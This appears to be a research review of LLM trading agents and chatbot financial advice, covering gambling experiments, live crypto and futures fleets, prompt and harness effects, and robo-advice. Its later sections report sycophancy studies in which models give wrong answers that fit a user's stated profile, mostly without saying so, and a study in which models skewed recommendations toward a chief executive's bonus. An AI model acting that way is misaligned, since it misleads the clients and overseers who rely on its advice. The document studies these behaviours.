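| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 5.4 |

Larger bets themselves make bankruptcy more likely, so Lee and colleagues also compared fixed and variable stakes with the same maximum. With a $70 maximum, Gemini went bankrupt in 20 per cent of games when it had to bet $70 each round and in 62 per cent when it could choose its stake. Its average stake was smaller when it could choose, but it played about twice as many rounds.

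A further test with Llama suggests that the bankruptcies came from continuing to play. The model went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it had to choose one stake and keep to it, and in 85 per cent when it could change the stake each round, even though its average stake was lower (about $31 rather than $37). After a first loss, it always bet again if it could change the stake, compared with 45 per cent of the time if it couldn't. Lee and colleagues see this as the point where loss-chasing happens. But they don't report how often Llama bet again after a first win in this test, so it may have kept playing whether it won or lost.

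Their figures for chasing within a game are harder to interpret. When models chose their stakes, the share of the balance they bet rose by an average of 58 per cent after a single loss and 28 per cent after a single win. This appears to show both loss-chasing and a house-money effect.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise after a loss is arithmetic. A model that bets $20 out of $100, loses, and bets $20 again has raised the share of its balance that it bets from 20 to 25 per cent without changing its stake. After a win, the same $20 would be only 14 per cent of the new $140 balance.

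A bigger problem is that the calculation counts every fall in the share of the balance bet as zero. Suppose a model alternates between betting 10 and 20 per cent of its balance, regardless of its results. Each increase counts as 100 per cent and each decrease as zero, so the model would show an average rise of about 50 per cent after both wins and losses. The figures therefore can't separate chasing from erratic betting. Comparing them with fixed betting doesn't help, because fixed stakes can't be erratic.

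The models' written reasoning is also weak evidence of a house-money effect. Lee and colleagues print three replies under that heading, from a related game that also started with $100. Two come from rounds with a balance of $100 or $80, when the model had no winnings. Some replies fit the break-even effect better. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, down to $66, wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100 by the end.

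Models took more risk when asked to set their own profit target. In a related game, they could stop or choose among three bets with the same average loss, from an even chance of a small win to a 10 per cent chance of nine times the stake. With a target, bankruptcies rose from about 19 to 36 per cent, and models chose the riskiest bet more often. Many then raised the target during play. A customer who tells an agent to set itself a profit goal might get similar behaviour, although a share portfolio, unlike these games, has a positive expected return over the long run.

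Prompts also strongly affected the results of the original slot machine experiment. In the tests with equal maximum stakes, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt with the plain prompt. With five extra passages, including the target, a hint of hidden patterns and the odds, they went bankrupt in 40 and 56 per cent of games respectively when they could stake up to $70.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues told models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When models could choose their stakes, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini and from 82 to 47 per cent for Llama. These instructions worked far better than the general advice to be rational in Bini and colleagues' study, probably because they told the models the best move. An investor can't do the same for an agent, since nobody knows in advance which trades will lose money.

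A later gambling experiment with GPT-4.1, *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), also found strong prompt effects. The economic identity assigned to the model changed how long it played and how much risk it reported taking. Its beliefs changed little with wins and losses, and its risk ratings did not predict its bets in the expected direction. Tests of risk-taking should therefore measure the model's bets rather than rely on what it writes about them.

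### What trading logs show

Hygentra AI also checked whether its four agents took more risk after losing. Naja and colleagues report that after one or two losing trades, none set a wider stop-loss (the price fall at which the software closes a position). One agent's typical stop narrowed from 1.25 to 1 per cent. This is mildly reassuring, but the prompt influenced the stops, and the test did not look at position size. A $2,000 position with a 1 per cent stop puts twice as much at risk as a $1,000 position with the same stop.

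Naja and colleagues also concluded that the agents did not trade more often after losses, because the share of trades that followed a loss matched the share of trades that lost money. For an agent that holds one position at a time, those shares must be almost equal, since each trade after the first follows exactly one other. An agent that waited a week after every win and one minute after every loss would still pass this test. Hygentra's agents could hold several positions at once, so the test has only a little value.

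Even with larger logs, it can be hard to tell whether past gains or losses changed how much risk a model took. In one of the live systems that Barton and colleagues studied, a slider fixed the leverage, so position size may reflect that setting rather than the model's reaction to its results. Past profits also tend to coincide with other conditions, such as a rising market, that could affect the next trade.

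### A test with randomised past profit

An experiment could remove these differences by copying an agent at one moment and changing only its past result. The three copies below would have the same prices, news, costs, instructions and cash to invest.

| Copy | Starting balance | Past result | Cash now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8,000 | $2,000 gain | $10,000 |
| B | $10,000 | None | $10,000 |
| C | $12,000 | $2,000 loss | $10,000 |

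Equal cash matters because an agent with more money can sensibly make a larger investment. The past result also must not help predict the next trade. An agent that earned the $2,000 through its own choices could reasonably infer that its method worked. The researchers should therefore assign the result at random, attribute it to an asset that is no longer available, and tell the agent both facts. The instructions should include no personality, profit target or limit on total losses, since each could give the copies a reason to act differently.

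The main measure of risk would be the size of the agent's next position multiplied by the volatility of what it buys. If copy A took more risk than B, that would be a house-money effect, particularly if A risked no more than the $2,000 it had gained. If C took more risk than B, it would be chasing its loss. The choices should include a broad fund and a bet with a small chance of a large gain, such as a cheap option, because people's loss-chasing seems to depend on having such a bet available.

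A second version would test paper gains and losses. Each copy would hold $6,000 in cash and shares now worth $4,000, but the shares would have cost $2,000, $4,000 or $6,000, depending on the copy. Comparing the two versions would show whether closing a position changes how much risk the copies take, as Imas found it does for people.

Because a model's answers vary, the researchers would need many runs. If position sizes typically varied by 10 per cent of the account, they would need about 390 independent runs per copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2 per cent. They should spread these runs over many market days so the result does not depend on one set of prices. They could also repeat the test with the past result hidden to see whether the copies still behaved differently.

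## What sets an agent's behaviour, and which fixes change it?

An agent's trades depend on its model, what the harness shows it and lets it do, and the customer's settings. The largest body of evidence on how these combine comes from DX Research Group, which built and runs the two systems that Barton and colleagues studied.

### Two fleets, one design

The token fleet ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Customers put 4,984 ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts. Each account's agent traded 12 memecoins, crypto tokens with no business behind them. About every five minutes, the harness gave the model the latest prices, the account's holdings and the customer's instructions, and the model had to buy, sell or do nothing. Customers could change the settings, pause the agent or withdraw uninvested money, but they could not choose trades. Each trade cost 2.3 per cent.

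The futures fleet started in June and was still running in mid-August, when the data end. Its agents traded about 100 perpetual futures at live prices, mostly in accounts with an imaginary $10,000. A few customers used real money. The fleet included more than 500 agents in total, with roughly 100 active at a time. Their scheduled runs were between 15 minutes and four hours apart.

Customers of both systems set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write a strategy in plain language.

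The median account in the token fleet finished with about half its starting value, and only 16 per cent of accounts made a profit. Barton and colleagues restated all the futures fleet's fees at one rate, which put its loss by 26 July at $217,000. Without fees it would still have lost $148,000, so fees explain about a third of the loss.

### Sliders and written instructions

Much of what looks like overtrading in the token fleet came from how customers set the activity slider. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on that fleet, reports that agents traded at 2.8 per cent of their decisions on the slider's lowest setting and 16.8 per cent on its highest. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it would trade about 8 times a day on the lowest setting and 48 on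 the highest. At a cost of 2.3 per cent a trade, 48 trades a day is very hard to justify, but the customer had asked for frequent trading.

In the futures fleet, each step up the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, so moving it from 1 to 5 would take an agent from, for example, 4 times its own money to 5.7 times. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in leverage. Barton and colleagues call leverage "essentially a configuration constant" and argue that the system around the model shapes behaviour more than anything in the strategy text.

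The paper's own figures suggest that customers' text matters more than that. The lasting differences between agents include differences in what customers wrote as well as in how they set the sliders. When a customer named a level of leverage in the text, the agent's leverage followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84). Customers also chose their own slider settings, and someone who picks the highest risk setting may well write a bolder strategy too.

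In the futures fleet, customers' insistent written instructions to trade routinely overrode a low setting on the activity slider. Such instructions had less effect in the token fleet, where they raised the trading rate at the lowest slider setting from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent of decisions, still far below the rate at the top setting.

### What the harness puts in front of the model

Each futures agent saw a short list of assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Agents opened 46.5 per cent of their positions in listed assets, compared with the 8.9 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. The list may not have caused these choices, because agents might have picked assets that had moved sharply even without it.

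Barton and colleagues therefore compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list agents saw, with the fourth-biggest, which was not. The two were otherwise very similar, but agents picked the third 1.75 times as often (interval 1.49 to 2.06). This is the most convincing causal result in the record.

It resembles the human habit of buying shares that attract attention, though here the designer decides what attracts it. The list of top gainers may also explain some apparent extrapolation. The assets that agents chose had gained an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous four hours, and their average return over the next four was close to zero. Agents chose these assets partly because the harness kept showing them the top gainers and some customers had asked for momentum strategies. An analyst who saw only the trades would conclude that the model chases rising prices.

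How cautious the model appeared about trading costs also depended on where and how the prompt presented them. In tests before the token fleet's launch, Barton and colleagues moved "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of the model's written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 per cent. Fees then became too prominent, and at one stage they were the leading reason for about a third of decisions not to trade. Presenting the fee next to the tokens' usual daily price moves, of 10 to 50 per cent, cut that share to under a tenth.

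Agents followed rough numerical guidance as if it were a set of rules. One version of the prompt suggested how often agents at each activity level should do nothing. Agents on the highest setting then traded in 8.3 per cent of their decisions, compared with 10.7 per cent for agents on the middle setting. Removing the numbers restored the intended order, with more trading at higher settings.

Another prompt told agents to "allocate up to 33%" to a token. Some treated this ceiling as a target and kept rebalancing towards it. As with funds A and B, this could make a whole fleet falsely appear to show the disposition effect.

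Old text can also keep influencing an agent. One futures agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that the customer had deleted but the agent's own notes had preserved. It was still citing the strategy three weeks later.

### Leverage that ignores volatility

The futures agents borrowed about as much to trade volatile assets as stable ones. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the asset's price had been in the previous 24 hours.

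| Group | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Forced liquidations | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

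In a forced liquidation, the exchange closes a position because its losses have used up nearly all the money the trader put in. With leverage of 5, a trader puts in $1,000 to hold a $5,000 position, and a price move of about 20 per cent against the position wipes out the $1,000. If hourly moves are independent, the typical daily move is about 1.5 per cent in the calmest group and 8.6 per cent in the wildest. A 20 per cent move is therefore about 13 times the typical daily move in the calmest group, but just over twice the typical daily move in the wildest.

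This is a different mistake from the house-money and break-even effects. Barton and colleagues found that the customer's settings affected leverage more than anything else they measured, including recent profit and loss. That is weak evidence against a large house-money or break-even effect in this fleet, but smaller ones could exist.

Forced liquidations ended only 205 of the 6,400 positions but accounted for 74 per cent of the total lost on losing trades. Agents that combined a momentum strategy with the highest trading frequency held about 11 per cent of positions but had 128 (62 per cent) of the liquidations. The exchange liquidated roughly 18 per cent of these agents' positions, compared with about 1.4 per cent of the rest. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions, none of which were liquidated.

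Barton and colleagues infer that customers choose this risk when they set up an agent. The pattern is striking and covers 70 agents, but a frequency slider doesn't change how far a price must fall before a liquidation, so turning it down might not have saved these accounts. Customers who want constant momentum trading may also ask for more leverage or looser stops.

### Gains that disappeared

At first sight, the futures agents seem to have kept winners too long, which is the reverse of the disposition effect. About 43 per cent of positions were at least 3 per cent ahead at some point within a day of opening, counting a falling price as a gain for an agent that had bet on a fall. Of these positions, 49.3 per cent closed at a loss, and only 13.3 per cent kept half or more of their best gain. An investor eager to sell winners would have taken many of those gains.

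Short holding times complicate this reading. In a sample from August, half of the agents' trades lasted about two hours or less. If holding times were similar in June and July, many of the 3 per cent gains must have come after the agent had closed the position. Some agents would then have closed losing positions before they recovered, rather than holding winners until they fell. Both behaviours are the opposite of the disposition effect, so the finding counts against it in either case.

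A 49 per cent failure rate does not show poor judgement either. Suppose a price has no trend and a position is 3 per cent ahead. The position is about as likely to lose those 3 points as to gain 3 more. If an agent waited for one or the other, about half of such winners would lose their gains. The agent would not have made a mistake, because the best price of the day is known only afterwards.

### The comparison with human traders

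Barton and colleagues also compared the futures agents with people trading on the same exchange in mid-August.

| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Winning trades, four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade, four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Bets on a rising price | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median position as a share of the account | 9.6% | 2.2% |

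The win rates come from only 353 agent trades. If those trades were independent, the margin of error on the 41 per cent would be about 5 percentage points either way. But most of the agents were betting on rising prices over the same four days. Barton and colleagues recommend widening the margin by a factor of 2.5 for such data, which gives about 13 points, more than the 9-point gap. A four-day fall in prices could have produced much of the difference.

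The human sample also makes human traders look better than they are, because it came from the exchange's leaderboard. It covered traders with between $1,000 and $100,000, which would exclude people who had lost everything. But the agents' paper accounts had some advantages over real ones. They didn't pay the regular funding charges on perpetual futures or the extra cost when an order fills at a worse price, and their simulated liquidations came about twice as late as the exchange's rules would require.

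DX Research Group also has an interest in these results, because it runs the platform and promotes the view that better software around the model is what matters. But it reported that its agents lost money and did worse than ordinary traders, which a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to publish.

### Asking for care, or building it into the order

The futures fleet's designers tried to make the model more careful by asking it to calculate and state its *liquidation distance*, which is how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position. The model did so in only 45 per cent of the runs in which it opened a position. It chose the same position sizes whether or not it stated the distance.

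Positions for which the model's output gave the distance to liquidation were liquidated 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others. Including the distance probably didn't cause the liquidations, since it may be more likely to appear in the output when the trade is aggressive. But having this information did not make the model's trades smaller.

The alternative was to attach two orders to each position as it opened, one to close it after a 2 per cent loss and the other to close it after a 4 per cent gain. Barton and colleagues calculated what each of the 6,400 positions would have earned with these orders. The average improvement was 0.39 per cent of the position (interval 0.21 to 0.57 per cent), or $19.50 on a $5,000 position.

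About 60 per cent of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. On a $5,000 position with leverage of 5, the automatic order limits the loss to about $100, while a liquidation costs nearly $1,000.

Even so, none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried made the fleet profitable. The best one still lost an average of about 0.1 per cent per position, though the interval included a small profit. This is probably because a price with no trend rises 4 per cent before it falls 2 per cent only one time in three, so the average result is zero before fees (a third of 4 minus two-thirds of 2) and negative after them. Exit orders can limit the size of a loss, but they can't correct a poor choice of asset.

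The same arithmetic makes the 39 basis points less certain to recur. If prices had no trend, the automatic orders would not have raised the average return before costs. They raised it during those 47 days because losing positions tended to lose more. In a market that bounces back after each fall, a 2 per cent stop would often sell just before the recovery.

Automatic orders can also fail. Over one 48-hour period, a software limit left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues propose opening each position and placing its protective order in a single step, so that neither can happen without the other.

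Their slogan, "mechanism over exhortation", fits the liquidation-distance test and Bini and colleagues' finding that a summary of investing biases made models' answers less rational. But in Barton and colleagues' tests, a prompt that asked for general restraint scored slightly better than the alternatives, a result they label provisional.

Specific instructions may also work better than ambitious ones. In the token fleet, customers who specified exits or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners, according to Barton and colleagues. Customers chose their own instructions, so those who wrote specific ones may simply have been better traders.

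### Reminding an agent to be cautious

*FINPERSONA-BENCH* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a cautious instruction loses its effect on an agent over time, using 18 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model traded one invented asset for 200 simulated days in a flat market, a crash or a bubble. It was given a cautious, balanced or aggressive personality at the start, and in half the runs the prompt repeated the core instruction every day.

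In the flat market, repetition brought cautious agents closer to their target in 17 of the 18 models but moved aggressive agents further from theirs in 16. The aggressive reminder included "CHASE THE BIG WINS", which is poor advice in a flat market. In the crash, repetition reduced the average *maximum drawdown*, the largest fall from a previous peak, from 26.2 to 22.9 per cent across all three personalities.

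Safder and colleagues attribute these differences to instructions losing influence as market information accumulates. As evidence, they report that the drawdown gap between agents with and without reminders was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the crash simulation as in the first. But maximum drawdown is cumulative, so it can only stay the same or get worse, and the panic began after day 80, well after the first quarter. The gap between two agents would therefore widen even if the difference in their caution stayed constant.

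A more basic problem is that Safder and colleagues describe the agents without reminders as stateless, meaning that each decision used only the original personality and that day's market data. If so, no market history was building up, and the experiment can't show that a growing history makes agents forget their instructions.

The cautious agents' target is questionable too. Safder and colleagues scored them on how close they came to holding 100 per cent cash. But the agents' assigned personality included a preference for "Index Funds, Bonds, and sector leaders", and neither it nor the reminder included an instruction to hold only cash. An agent that bought some of the asset could have been following its instructions.

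A smaller test supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the all-cash target by an average of 90 percentage points when given the cautious personality once, and by 73 points with daily reminders. When a two-sentence prompt included the cash target as a number, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all hit it exactly, with or without reminders.

The token fleet had trouble because its model treated rough numbers as rules, but here the same tendency helped. A customer who wants at least half the account in cash should probably state that as a number, and avoid numbers for anything that is only a preference.

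### Telling an agent about its risks

Another possible fix is to show the agent how its earlier orders broke the risk limits. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested this with TradeArena, a simulator that checks each proposed trade against fixed limits and reduces or blocks those that exceed them. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether. In some runs the model received accurate reports of its blocked orders and trading costs, in others it received invented reports in the same format, and in the rest it received none. The table shows the return in each case.

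| Model | Accurate reports | Invented reports | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% |

Three of the five models lost less with accurate reports than with none, but all of them lost money. Chance could explain much of the difference. With accurate reports, Gemini lost 30.8 per cent in this experiment and 19.9 per cent in a separate one. That 11-point gap is larger than GPT-5.5's 8-point benefit from accurate reports.

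Xue also found that models proposed smaller positions after the limits had cut or blocked an order. Gemini's average proposed exposure fell from 128 to 80 per cent of the account. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the limits intervene when a proposal is unusually large, and the next one is likely to be closer to normal. Comparing results with and without reports is more informative. Towards the end of the run, Gemini proposed exposure of 61 per cent with accurate reports and 101 per cent without them, but the reports made little difference for Kimi.

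An agent that responds to risk reports will also respond to false ones. Xue falsely told three models that they had committed serious violations, and all three reduced their exposure. Returns for GPT-5.5 and Claude were about 9 points lower than with accurate reports, while Gemini's were slightly higher. A fault in the monitoring software could therefore change how an agent trades even when nothing is wrong with the account.

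Hard limits don't depend on the model's response. In a test with 51 American shares, GPT-5.5 at one point proposed putting the equivalent of 160 per cent of the account into Alphabet's two classes of shares, whose prices move almost identically. The limits cut this to 9.5 per cent. Gemini made a similar proposal, for 100 per cent of the account.

But limits can also reduce returns. Xue ran two other models, which the paper doesn't name, with and without limits over the same 52 weeks. The limits reduced the maximum drawdown from 40.0 to 38.3 per cent for one model and from 31.7 to 27.7 per cent for the other, but they lowered the return from −16.6 to −30.6 per cent and from −8.9 to −10.3 per cent respectively. A cap on position size restricts good trades as well as bad ones, and it doesn't prevent a long series of small losses.

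### How much of a bias is a design choice?

Barton and colleagues conclude that the system around a model determines its behaviour more than the model does. Their two fleets can't establish that, because the models varied so little. Every token agent ran on Qwen3-235B, and on one day in July, 86 of the 91 active futures agents ran on Qwen3.7 Plus. Differences between accounts using the same model had to come from something else. A habit that the whole fleet shared, such as ignoring volatility, could come from the model, the harness or both.

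Tests that change the model give mixed results. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the futures fleet with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But the models differed in consistency. When they had to choose a trade in the same situation three times, Claude changed its choice in 35 per cent of cases and the Qwen models in about 90 to 95 per cent.

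Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran four agent designs with five older models for two months and found that the design affected results more than the model did. But the model made a large difference within a single design. One agent trading Tesla shares gained 40.8 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 10.6 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. *TrustTrade* (2026) reports that differences between models strongly affect trading results across several agent designs.

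A bias belongs to the model if it persists when the harness changes but varies with the model. By that standard, the preference for listed assets comes mostly from the design, because agents favoured an asset when the list included it. Customers largely chose the token fleet's heavy trading, within a range that the designers offered. How an agent responds to a reminder depends more on the model. In the crash that Safder and colleagues studied, daily reminders greatly reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's losses but greatly increased Qwen2.5-7B's.

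The same distinction applies to the disposition effect. GPT-4o readily sold winners in Hashimoto and colleagues' test, but that result covers one model and one prompt, and it might disappear in a harness that hides the purchase price.

A broker can act before anyone knows what causes the agents' behaviour. It can't retrain another company's model, but it can change which assets the agents can trade, reduce the leverage it allows as volatility rises, and refuse to open a position without protective orders. These changes would have prevented many of the futures fleet's worst losses, but they would not have given the agents any skill at choosing trades. Barton and colleagues found no sign of such skill in either fleet.

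## Does advice from a chatbot correct a client's biases or feed them?

An adviser can pass on an investing mistake by believing it or by agreeing with a client who does. An adviser who expects last year's best fund to do best again will recommend it even to clients who had never considered it. Better information helps in that case, but not when the adviser already knows better and goes along with a client who wants the fund, which an adviser may do to keep the client happy or to earn a commission.

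Chatbots can do both. Recent models give fairly sensible general advice, but they seem much less reliable when the client's question already contains a mistake.

### Human advisers and robo-advisers

Human advisers set a low standard for chatbots to meet. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) uses records of 3,276 Canadian advisers and 488,263 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013, including the advisers' own investments. The advisers traded often, chased returns and bought expensive funds for themselves as well as for their clients. On average, clients bought funds that had beaten 60 per cent of all funds over the previous year, and advisers bought funds that had beaten 63 per cent. Fund fees averaged 2.36 per cent a year for clients and 2.43 per cent for advisers, and both groups had an alpha of about −3 per cent a year after fees.

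Advisers mostly kept these habits after they left the industry and had no clients to impress, so they probably believed in what they recommended. They also strongly influenced their clients. Client characteristics such as age, income and risk tolerance explained only 1 per cent of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 16.5 per cent. Clients might simply have chosen like-minded advisers, so Linnainmaa and colleagues also looked at clients who had to switch because their adviser had died, retired or resigned, and found that the adviser still mattered.

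Financial advisers in the Boston area generally failed to correct clients' mistaken beliefs and often reinforced those that helped them sell expensive funds. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent them trained actors with different portfolios and beliefs. Some posed as investors who wanted to chase past returns or held a lot of their employer's shares, while others already had cheap, diversified index funds. Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, a statement about the study, reports that advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5 per cent of more than 250 visits and strongly pushed actively managed funds in half. Advisers with a fiduciary duty to the client gave less biased advice than brokers.

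Removing commissions would help in Boston but would do much less in Canada, where advisers made the same mistakes with their own money.

Robo-advisers have a better record. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied an Indian broker's customers who started using a tool that proposed a better-diversified portfolio. The tool reduced the disposition effect and trend-chasing but did not eliminate them. Customers who had owned only a few stocks became better diversified and earned better returns. Those who already owned many stocks traded more, but their average performance did not improve.

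Later work supports both parts of that result. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of robo-advice. Rossi and Utkus found that it helped most when investors started with poorly diversified portfolios, and Bianchi and Brière found that it increased attention and trading among employees with saving plans.

Chatbots may not correct biases as well as classic robo-advisers do. A robo-adviser applies the same formula whatever the customer says, but a chatbot could agree with a customer who insists that a losing share is bound to recover.

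### What chatbots recommend

*Biased echoes*, by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, is the most critical study of chatbot portfolios. The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and willingness to take risks, and collected 270 answers. They compared the recommended portfolios with a cheap global stock fund.

The models put more than 93 per cent of the share investments in US companies, compared with 59 per cent for the world fund. Over half of the money went into individual shares or actively managed funds. Up to 28 per cent went into the three shares that investors had traded most over the previous three months, compared with 9 per cent for the world fund. Winder and colleagues call this trend-chasing, but heavy trading in a share doesn't mean that its price has risen. It is probably closer to the human habit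 of buying whatever is in the news. A summary of another study, *AI managed household portfolios*, also attributes AI recommendations of large technology shares mainly to media attention, and reports that they earned no extra return after adjusting for risk.

Portfolio concentration depended heavily on what the client said about risk. In one comparison, the most-traded shares made up 0.67 per cent of the portfolio for cautious investors and 38 per cent for bold ones. A greater willingness to take risk can justify holding more shares and fewer bonds, but not putting over a third of the money into three popular companies.

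Part of this could come from the prompt, which asked for a table of named investments with their ticker symbols. When Winder and colleagues added an instruction to avoid poor diversification and active management, trend-chasing fell to about the world fund's level and the US share fell to about 80 per cent. A simple request to avoid management fees did much less and left over 48 per cent in individual shares and active funds. Bini and colleagues' summary of investing biases had made models' answers less rational, so it may help more to name the features the portfolio should have.

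Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *AI Financial Advice*, using a newer model and more realistic questions. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for spending and investment advice. They then adjusted the requests to fit simulated people at each age, gave the adjusted requests to GPT-5.2, and calculated what would happen to someone who followed the advice for life.

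Over 99 per cent of the simulated people would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, with only a few per cent in individual companies, gold or cryptocurrency. The proportion in shares would fall after the age of 45. For most respondents, this would be closer to what economists recommend than their current behaviour is. The August version of *AI Financial Advice* reports similar patterns with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

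The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Winder and colleagues compared chatbots with an index fund, while Choukhmane and colleagues also compared them with what people do now, which is often worse. Choukhmane's team also sorted investments into broad classes, so a diversified fund that held only American shares would have counted in the chatbot's favour. Winder and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found similar concentration, but nobody seems to have done so with a 2026 model.

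GPT-5.2's advice rarely included rebalancing, a flaw that can leave clients taking more risk after gains. If an investor has 60 per cent of a portfolio in shares and the shares rise by half while the rest stays flat, shares become 69 per cent of the portfolio. Unless the adviser suggests rebalancing, the client is left with a riskier portfolio. The result resembles the house-money effect, although it can happen without the client or the model treating the gain as spare money. A more technical prompt that referred to portfolio theory improved other parts of the advice but did not make recommendations to rebalance more common.

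*One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that web search made the portfolios of four models more diversified, but it also made the recommendations of three of them more similar across clients.

### When the client's opinion becomes the answer

Chatbots give great weight to how much risk clients say they can tolerate, according to *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), but people don't answer that question consistently. A client who feels braver after a good month may report a higher tolerance and receive a riskier portfolio, even though nothing else has changed. The paper acknowledges that a human or robo-adviser relying on the same answer would have the same problem.

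The advice also depends on the chatbot. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes a test in which GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors. The models did not always choose the same portfolio for the same investor, so a client who dislikes one model's answer may be able to find one that supports their view.

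*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for sycophancy using questions about company accounts. In some runs, the user rejected the model's answer or proposed a wrong one. In others, the prompt included a user profile with beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

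| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | Conflicting profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 69 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 71 | 24 |

GPT-5.2 stayed accurate under open disagreement but not when given the conflicting profile. Extra text alone doesn't explain this, because a neutral passage left its accuracy at 83 per cent. In about three-quarters of its wrong answers with the conflicting profile, it did not acknowledge that the profile had affected the result. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 67 per cent when another model first removed the biased material.

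On a harder test, in which models had to search company filings, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66 per cent with the profile and 65 per cent without it. Most of the other models still did worse with the profile.

These questions had correct answers that didn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as figures in annual reports. Investment advice is harder to judge because an adviser is supposed to take the client's wishes into account. A client who can't sleep when shares fall should probably own fewer of them. But if a client is sure that a particular share will recover, that is a forecast, which the adviser should check. A fair test of sycophancy in advice would keep the client's finances and goals fixed and change only such forecasts. Zhao and colleagues work for Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, but their results don't make the technology look good.

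Models may also favour whoever they work for. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, had eight models recommend how much of a company's investment budget to cut. In some runs, cutting it would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. The bonus raised the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points when the model reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 points when it reported to an outside auditor. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but the evidence is stronger when the chief executive runs are compared with the auditor and board runs combined (p = 0.027).

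So and Imas did not test retail advice, but their result raises the question of whether a broker's chatbot might encourage trading without being told to when the broker earns more from customers' trades. In a follow-up with four models, telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not affect the recommendation cut the bonus's influence by about four-fifths. General reminders about conflicts or other stakeholders worked less well.

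### Talking someone out of a misconception

A chatbot can change a client's mind if its designers instruct it to. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked American adults to rate their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). These included errors about predicting returns, diversification and fund costs. Each person then talked with GPT-4o about the misconception they believed most strongly. The model's prompt included explanations from finance professors.

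In the first of three experiments, with 239 participants after exclusions, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement they also discussed. The change was still present ten days later among those who returned. On average, people moved towards having no opinion rather than disagreeing with the misconception.

The second experiment tested whether the conversation or the correction did the work. It compared four groups, with 721 people after exclusions.

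| What participants did | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task |
|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct the belief | −49 points |
| Talked to a chatbot told only to discuss it | +2 points (not significant) |
| Wrote down their own reasons for the belief | +1 point (not significant) |
| Did an unrelated task | – |

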